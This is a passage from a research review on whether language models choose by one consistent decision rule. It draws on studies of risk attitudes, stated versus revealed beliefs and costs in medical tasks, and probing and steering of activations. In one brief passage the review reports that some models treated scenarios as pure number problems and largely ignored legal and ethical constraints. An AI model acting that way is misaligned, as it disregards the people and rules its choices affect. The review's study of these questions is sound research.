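Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. In the strongest models, the differences between versions largely disappeared, which is evidence against strong risk weighting. But these prompts gave the threshold or the payoffs in numbers. The results show that capable models come close to expected value when the problem is set out that way, but they are weaker evidence of what the models do when nobody states the stakes.

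Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for a single rule. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, they conclude that newer models are more consistent because they more often maximize expected value. In one task, models chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens on average, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The gamble had an expected value of 10 tokens and the sure amounts were whole numbers, so an expected-value maximizer who took the sure tokens in a tie would switch at about 9.5. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol also treated each scenario as a problem about numbers, largely ignoring what the payoffs consisted of and even legal and ethical constraints.

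This breadth strengthens the claim. A curved utility function and an opposite attitude to risk can cancel out and look like expected value, but they would have to cancel out for every kind of payoff. However, all the bets had even odds, so they can't show how models treat small chances or near-certainties, where the Allais choices distinguish between the rules.

Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit the trend toward risk neutrality. It was more averse to risk than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on the topic. Its switching point also moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues infer that scaling doesn't inevitably lead to risk neutrality. None of these three studies estimated the models' values separately from their attitudes to risk, as the recovery example requires.

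### Do stated beliefs explain the choices?

Rules such as expected utility take beliefs as an input. If a model follows one of them and reports its beliefs honestly, those beliefs should explain what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify something belief-like in a model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the link to action. The study's title at the ICLR conference was *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*

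The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then checked two conditions.

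The first is sufficiency, which means that once we know the stated probability, the model's action should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30 percent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, 20 of whom are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, 10 of whom are ill. Half of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with a sixth of the others, so the model's decisions contain information about illness that its stated probabilities do not.

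The second is monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward the actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

Both conditions hold for a very broad class of choosers, whatever their utilities. These choosers pick the probability q(a) of each action a to maximize

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility and C is a penalty that can make them choose somewhat randomly or stay close to a default. Failing either condition therefore counts against every rule in the class, provided the stated probabilities are the model's real beliefs.

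All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, mostly by small margins. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15 percent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the other three models. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker form, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

The models may have a rule despite the failures of sufficiency. Belief and action came from separate conversations, and the model may have believed something slightly different in each. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two models, differences between the lines explained about half of the variation in each model's stated probabilities. If beliefs shift this much, an action can carry information about the patient that is absent from a belief reported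 in another conversation. Asking for the belief and the action after the same reasoning would be a fairer test.

Passing the test would not identify a rule either. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model satisfies both conditions, some chooser in the class they study holds the stated beliefs and behaves identically. They describe passing as a failure to falsify the stated beliefs, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. The result also holds for choosers who weigh risk as prospect theory describes, so passing can't distinguish that theory from expected utility. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. But the analysis allowed any utility function that increases with profit, so many attitudes to risk would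 have counted as rational.

### Stated and revealed objectives

Researchers can compare a model's objectives with its choices in the same way. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same models and medical tasks, and estimated the loss that each model's decisions implied for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing, 4p for ruling out the illness and 0.5 for deferring. The choice with the lowest expected loss is to rule out the illness when p is below 12.5 percent, defer when it is between 12.5 and 50 percent, and diagnose when it is above 50 percent.

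The researchers asked each model which costs it would use and fitted another set of costs to its decisions. They then counted how often each set, combined with the probabilities, gave the model's decision. For the last column of the table, they included the model's own earlier probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
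|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' stated costs predicted their decisions poorly, but this is only weak evidence against a single rule, because a model can follow a rule it can't describe. The fitted costs had an advantage over the stated ones because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which could reflect either a deferral cost near zero or a habit of always deferring.

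The last column contains a better test. A rule with separate inputs for beliefs and values should use the same costs whether or not the prompt repeats the model's own probability. Instead, the implied costs changed substantially when the prompt repeated it, and the models deferred less. When the prompt supplied accurate probabilities, the costs changed so much that the benefit predicted from fixed costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation was 0.75 when the costs were refitted to the new decisions.

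This counts against the simplest single rule, expected utility with fixed costs. A rule that includes an aversion to unknown odds could still explain the behavior, because the prompt presented the figure as an estimate someone had already made. A model following that rule might defer when the odds seem vague and decide once they seem firm.

Changing the models' values worked better. When prompts specified the costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though they often fell short or went too far. Predictions of the benefit had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual benefit when they assumed a model would fully adopt the new costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs it had adopted. Here, at least, the models behaved roughly as if the prompt had changed one input and left their beliefs unchanged.

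### Do different ways of asking agree?

If a model's answers come from one set of values and one rule, different ways of eliciting its preferences should give similar results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts about AI policy. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It then chose between its own answer and the ready-made ones. The researchers fixed their statistical tests before looking at the results.

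Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In ten of them, the ratings reliably predicted the choices across all four collections of situations. The typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Option order affected the choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned toward option A and eight toward option B, by as much as 16 percentage points.

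Ratings and choices agreed more with each other than either did with free answers. The researchers scored each model's ratings, choices and free answers on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. In one situation, for example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. A different response won all eight of its comparisons, and the model's free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

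Such a mismatch would count against a single scale of value if all three methods measured that scale well. But other models had to label the values in the free answers, and different labelers gave different results. None of the correlations between value profiles met the study's standard for coverage. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore conclude only that the evidence doesn't support one value profile across all the methods.

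All 17 configurations that qualified for the last test preferred their own answers to the ready-made ones. A single set of values could explain this, because a model would probably write answers that suit its values. A simple tendency to favor familiar text could also explain it. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by including answers from other models that match the tested model's values but not its style.

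Wording can also create disagreements between methods. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares stated preferences with revealed ones, guards against this by asking about all 240 ordered pairs of 16 values in five phrasings. A model's ratings can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each sum in a separate prompt, they gave strong ratings even to small sums and only slightly stronger ones to larger sums. Their ratings rose almost in proportion to the amount when they rated all the sums together.

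The models' choices between gambles were closer to the second pattern. A researcher who took the isolated ratings as utilities would therefore expect much more caution about gains, and much more gambling to avoid losses, than the models showed. So we can't treat every number a model gives as a measure of the utilities it chooses by. The model could still choose by a single rule, since it could produce ratings by one process and choices by another.

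### Why the best-fitting formula may not be the process

Researchers can also fit several formulas to recorded choices and see which fits best. Marks and Vollberg did this for nine chat models choosing between sure sums and 50-50 gambles, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine. In its usual form, it values a gain of x at x^α and a loss of x at −λx^α. An α below 1 makes each extra pound count for less. λ measures loss aversion, so with λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain.

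The estimates of λ ranged around 1, from 0.88 to 1.59. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion, and the standard estimate for people is about 2.25. When both α and λ are 1, prospect theory's values are the amounts of money themselves, and on even-odds gambles its formula gives expected value. Prospect theory can therefore fit best even when a model stays very close to expected value. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 percent when it had the lower.

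Most of the models also took the sure sum when the expected values were equal, and prospect theory can reproduce this with a slightly curved value function. With α = 0.98, £5 for sure is worth 4.84, which is more than the 4.77 for a coin flip for £10 or nothing. If the prize rises to £10.50, the flip is worth 5.01, which is more than the sure sum. A program that calculated expected values and took the sure option in a tie would make the same two choices without any curve.

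The two procedures differ on losses. With the same α, prospect theory gives a sure loss of £5 a value of −4.84λ and a coin flip between losing £10 and losing nothing a value of −4.77λ, so it predicts the flip, whereas the program would still take the sure loss. Choices between losses with equal expected value therefore distinguish the two procedures, but a good overall fit can hide which option is chosen in these cases.

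When several formulas are compared, one will fit best even if none fits well. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble on 32 percent of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and on 23 percent when it had the lower, and none of the formulas described its choices well. Researchers can check the comparison by simulating choices from a known rule and running the same analysis on them. If the analysis identifies a different rule, then finding that this rule fits best on real data is only weak evidence that the model follows it.

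The parameters can also depend on the task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a learning model to five earlier language models in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players discover by trial and error which decks of cards pay best. In these fits, four of the five were more loss-averse than people, while Marks and Vollberg's models showed little loss aversion. The two studies used different language models and formulas, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to think that λ is a fixed part of how language models decide. Evidence for that would be a similar λ in the same model when it learns the payoffs from experience and when it reads them in a prompt.

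## What evidence from inside the network or its training would show consolidation?

Two systems that give the same answers can respond differently when someone alters their internal workings. In the earlier example, one program stores a score for each outcome and the other stores an answer for every pair. If a programmer raises the kayak's score in the first program, the answer changes for every pair in which the kayak moves ahead of the other outcome. Changing one entry in the second program's table changes only that answer.

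A trained network has no labeled scores or tables, so researchers have to look for quantities such as probabilities and utilities in its activations. The evidence they find can have four levels of strength:

1. They can read the quantity from the activations.
2. Changing the quantity changes the network's choices.
3. Changing it by a known amount shifts the choices by the amount that a particular decision rule predicts.
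4. The same components produce these shifts in unrelated topics.

The first two levels of evidence establish that a network represents something like a belief or a value and uses it. Identifying the decision rule requires quantitative predictions, and showing that the network has one mechanism instead of several requires comparisons across topics.

### Reading a quantity

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read the outcome's description. The probes predicted held-out choices better in larger models and in deeper layers. As models grew, the probes' accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. Larger models' choices are easier to predict because they are more regular, but that alone would not explain why the gap narrowed.

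The probes show that a model's activations contain information about its preferences, but not that the model uses it. *Utility Engineering* compares the models' choices with the probes' predictions without changing the activations. A probe could also predict choices from the topic. If a model's activations encode that an outcome concerns poverty and that poverty is falling, a weighted sum of those features may predict the model's choice even if the model never compares values. Gilg and colleagues checked for this with a separate text-embedding model, and their probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted preferences better than probes on the embeddings did. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats probing mainly as a way to locate information, not to establish what causes an output.

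Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found a case where the information is present but models mostly fail to combine it. They asked two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models to label the risk of 768 patients from a diabetes dataset as high or low. The prompt described each patient and stated how costly a missed case was compared with a false alarm. If a missed case is twice as costly, the model should answer "high" whenever the probability of diabetes is above one third. If it is 20 times as costly, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. When false alarms are the costlier error, the thresholds are 67 and 95 percent. Raising the ratio from 2 to 20 should therefore push answers toward "high" when missed cases are costlier and toward "low" when false alarms are.

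Probes could read a patient's risk from all four models about as accurately as standard statistical classifiers predict it. They could also read which error was costlier, although this is easy in the early layers because the two kinds of prompt use different words. Yet the answers moved in both correct directions in only two of 12 combinations of model and wording, which were the two larger models with the original wording. Both failed when the researchers rephrased the sentence about costs. In eight combinations, the answers moved mostly the same way whichever error was costlier, so the models seemed to react to the number's size rather than its meaning.

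### Changing a quantity

Steering experiments provide evidence at the second level. For example, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's default persona along their value direction and moved the share of choices in favor of a task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did something similar for risk. They gave Gemma-2-9B 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice they kept the gamble the model picked and replaced the other with a random one, so the gambles it preferred most stayed longest. They used this to measure how strongly the model preferred each gamble, then fitted a weighted sum of activations to predict that measure. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model take more risks in four test choices, such as one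 between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction built from words associated with risk and safety had little effect.

This is good evidence that something in the activations controls how much the model gambles, but several quantities could have that effect. Suppose the model followed Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and dollars as utility. It would value the 80 percent chance of $4,000 at 0.64 × $4,000 = $2,560 and take the sure $3,000. If steering raised its estimate of the chance to 90 percent, the gamble would be worth $3,240. If steering changed its risk function to r(p) = p instead, the gamble would be worth $3,200. Either change would make the model gamble, but only the second would change its decision rule.

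The directions that best predict a choice aren't always the ones that control it. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B play betting games with negative expected returns. They built a direction from the difference between the models' activations in high-bet and low-bet rounds. Adding it changed how much both models wagered, though the effect was clearer in Gemma. They found other features that predicted risky betting, but adjusting those did not change the wagers.

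Models that reason in writing pose another problem, because part of the decision may pass through the text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Before the model began to reason, a probe detected with perfect accuracy whether it had the key. But editing activations during the reasoning had limited success in changing its moves. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from another decision, the model's move followed the new text. The move it would have made if forced to answer typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so an edit near the end could also come too late.

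### Predicting the size of the shift

Suppose a model can choose between $45 for sure and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of $100 and nothing otherwise. Researchers find where the network represents that chance and raise the represented value from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing the prompt. We can predict how the model's choices should shift by treating dollars as utility and adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of $15, to the difference between the two options' values.

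For an expected-utility maximizer, the edit raises the gamble's value from $30 to $60, or from $15 below the sure sum to $15 above it. The share of choices for the gamble therefore rises from Φ(−1), or 16 percent, to Φ(1), or 84 percent. A worst-case chooser still values the gamble at $0. A stored ranking doesn't take the gamble's probability as an input, so the edit doesn't change the gamble's place in it.

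| Procedure | Gamble's value at 0.3 | Gamble's value at 0.6 | Share choosing the gamble, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $30 | $60 | 16% and 84% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | $9 | $36 | 1% and 27% |
| Worst case | $0 | $0 | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| Stored ranking, gamble level with $30 | $30 | $30 | 16% and 16% |

Neither the worst-case chooser nor the stored ranking responds to this edit. The researchers can tell them apart by raising the network's estimate of the gamble's lowest payoff from $0 to $60, because the worst-case chooser will then usually take the gamble, while the stored ranking still won't respond. The risk-weighted chooser is harder to identify, because an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of money puts the same dollar values on single-prize gambles like this one. To tell those two apart, the researchers would also need gambles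 that pay something even in the worst case.

The test also depends on changing only the probability. The simplest method would be to copy in the activations from a prompt that states a 60 percent chance, but this might also copy the finished answer, in which case a network that looked up its answers would pass. Taking the estimate from an unrelated prompt, such as a forecast with a 60 percent chance of rain, would be safer. Researchers could then ask the model for the gamble's chance of winning, to confirm that the estimate moved to about 60 percent. They could also check that the model's choices between sure sums stayed the same.

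Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and is then told which one the user wanted. The model is not told how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal assistant starts with probabilities for the possible preferences, updates them by Bayes' rule after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

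The researchers compared two models from an earlier study, both based on the same version of Gemma 2 9B. One was trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which reflect uncertainty about the user, and the other on the flights the user wanted. The first model matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent.

The researchers injected a belief, such as that the user wants a cheap flight, by averaging the activations from 500 cases where that belief was strong and mixing the average into the model's own activations. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the model trained on the ideal assistant was right 77 percent of the time, while the other model was right 52 percent of the time, close to chance. Random changes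 of the same size had almost no effect.

In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read each model's beliefs, then calculated which flight had the highest expected utility under those beliefs. For the model trained on the ideal assistant, choosing that flight raised agreement with the assistant only from 84 to 86 percent, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as expected utility allows. For the other model, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent, which suggests that its beliefs were useful but its choices did not make full use of them.

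This experiment goes beyond ordinary steering because a decision rule predicted when the recommendation should change. But it tested which flight the model recommended, not how far its choice probabilities moved. The only benchmark was expected utility, and a more cautious rule might have recommended the same flight in many cases. The edits also had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens, since editing a single layer and position had no effect. Edits that broad would be hard to calibrate to a precise change such as 0.3 to 0.6.

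### Finding the same components in different topics

A network could follow the same rule for money and medicine but carry it out with two separate mechanisms. It would pass a behavioral transfer test, yet further training could change one mechanism without changing the other. To test whether the topics share a mechanism, researchers could learn the probability direction from money gambles and use it to edit the model's estimate in a medical question.

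Suppose the model follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and values full recovery at 1, a certain partial recovery at 0.64, and no improvement at 0. It must choose between the certain partial recovery and a treatment that brings either full recovery or no improvement. If an edit learned from choices about money raises the model's estimate of the chance of full recovery from 70 to 90 percent, the treatment's value should rise from 0.49 to 0.81, and the model should switch to the treatment. If the model used a separate mechanism for medicine, the edit might do nothing.

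The size of the shift matters because some components affect every topic without belonging to a decision rule. For example, a component that helps the network write the letter "A" could change its answers to any two-option question, but it would not produce the different shifts that the rule predicts for different probabilities and prizes.

The available evidence suggests that models' representations of risk have limited overlap across tasks. Lee and colleagues compared three betting tasks, which were a slot machine, a choice of investments and a wheel whose odds the models never saw. The probe weights that best predicted bankruptcy in each task were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. When the researchers instead took the average difference between games that ended in bankruptcy and games the model chose to stop, the three tasks shared a small component.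 These results give little support to a single mechanism for risk, though orthogonal weights don't prove that the mechanisms are separate. A network can store the same information in several directions, and a probe may pick up a different one for each task.

Zhu and colleagues' method had a broader effect. Steering changed choices between gambles and also how risky Gemma-2-9B rated everyday acts, such as cheating on an exam. But it worked best at layer 39 for the gambles and at layer 8 for the ratings, so the two effects may depend on different parts of the network. The ratings are also judgments about the world, and a model could change those without changing how it weighs risk.

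### Watching the mechanisms change

Consolidation is a change, so to show it researchers would need a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. If they found one decision rule in the finished network, they couldn't tell from that network alone whether the rule had replaced separate habits or had been there from the start.

Suppose that at an early checkpoint, the edit learned from money gambles shifts money choices by 30 percentage points and medical choices by 2. At a late checkpoint, it shifts them by 30 and 28 points, as expected if a single rule governs both. This would show that a shared mechanism had developed, but the old habits might still be active. So the researchers would also disable the components that once handled only money choices. If this disrupted money choices at the early checkpoint but not at the late one, it would show that the shared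 mechanism had replaced them.

Comparing models of different sizes gives weaker evidence of consolidation. Developers train each size separately, so a large model's mechanisms did not replace those of a smaller one. The models may also differ in their training data and post-training.

The utility probes of Mazeika and colleagues form a series of this kind for choice, but they show that utilities become easier to read with scale, not that separate mechanisms merge. The diabetes experiment is a smaller comparison. In the two larger models, the patients for whom activations shifted most when the worse error changed also tended to be those for whom answers shifted most, with correlations as high as 0.73 in Qwen2.5 32B and 0.66 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the two smaller models, the correlation was moderately negative. The larger models' answers seem to be more closely connected to how bad each error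 is, although the failures with reworded prompts suggest that the connection is fragile.

In the flight models, probes detected almost no sign of the ideal assistant's beliefs in the original Gemma model but decoded them well after training on the assistant's recommendations. Training can therefore install beliefs that a model uses in its choices. But the experiment covered only one task, so it could not show one mechanism replacing several.

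Researchers can also test for a single procedure that takes values as an input by retraining a model's values on one kind of question, which should change its answers to other kinds. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on test questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. On open questions, it named the option with the highest utility 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before training. They take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after they change. However, the rates are low, and a question such as which painting to save from a fire does not test how the model handles risk.

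### Testing the methods on networks with a known rule

Researchers should test a method for finding decision rules on networks whose rules they know before they trust it. One control would compare a network trained on a rule with a network trained on a table of the same choices. But a network given only the rule's choices might memorize them, so the training has to make one of the two solutions, memorizing the choices or learning the rule, ineffective.

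Suppose researchers write 200 gambles and give each a code name, such as K17. They train two networks to choose between pairs of gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would. For the first network, they shuffle the code names before every question, so only the stated payoffs and probabilities help it choose. For the second, they shuffle the descriptions, so it has to memorize what to do with each name. In the final test, every name appears with its correct description. If training succeeds, the networks give the same answers for all 19,900 pairs, but only the first works them out from the payoffs and probabilities.

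A probe might read the probabilities from both networks, because the prompt states them and the second network may represent them without using them. Raising a network's internal estimate of a probability should change choices only in the first network. A third network trained on the worst-case rule would show whether the method can distinguish one rule from another, as well as a rule from a table.

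Such controls could also provide an estimate of the method's false-positive rate, which has so far been a guess. If the researchers trained 20 table networks and the method wrongly found a rule in two of them, the rate would be about 10 percent. In the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, evidence that reliable raised the probability of a single rule from 0.2 to 0.7. The false-positive rate might be higher in a chat model, whose mechanisms are likely to be messier than those of a small network built for the purpose.

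The two trained flight models come close to this control, since they share a starting point and a training procedure and differ only in the answers they learned from. The injected beliefs did distinguish them, but the models also made different recommendations, so a behavioral test could have distinguished them too. A harder test of the method would use two networks that behave identically.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used known values to test the simpler question of whether models can report how they choose. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and each character picked the option with the higher weighted total. They trained GPT-4o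 and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

Both models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the result.

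Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting weights that the researchers had not trained into them.

A correlation of 0.74 means the reports account for about 55 percent of the variation in the weights, so they could help researchers decide which quantities to look for in the activations. But a report can be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choices. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught a model both to pick high ceilings for him and, separately, to describe him as someone who likes them. The researchers leave open whether the models introspect.

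The reports also concern values, not the decision rule. Every character chose by weighted total, and the researchers estimated the models' weights by assuming that the models did the same. The models may have learned one weighing procedure that they apply with 100 sets of weights, or they may have learned 100 separate habits. A follow-up could train models on characters, half of whom choose by weighted total and half by each option's worst attribute. Researchers would know each character's rule and could check whether the models' reports and the methods for reading activations identify it correctly.
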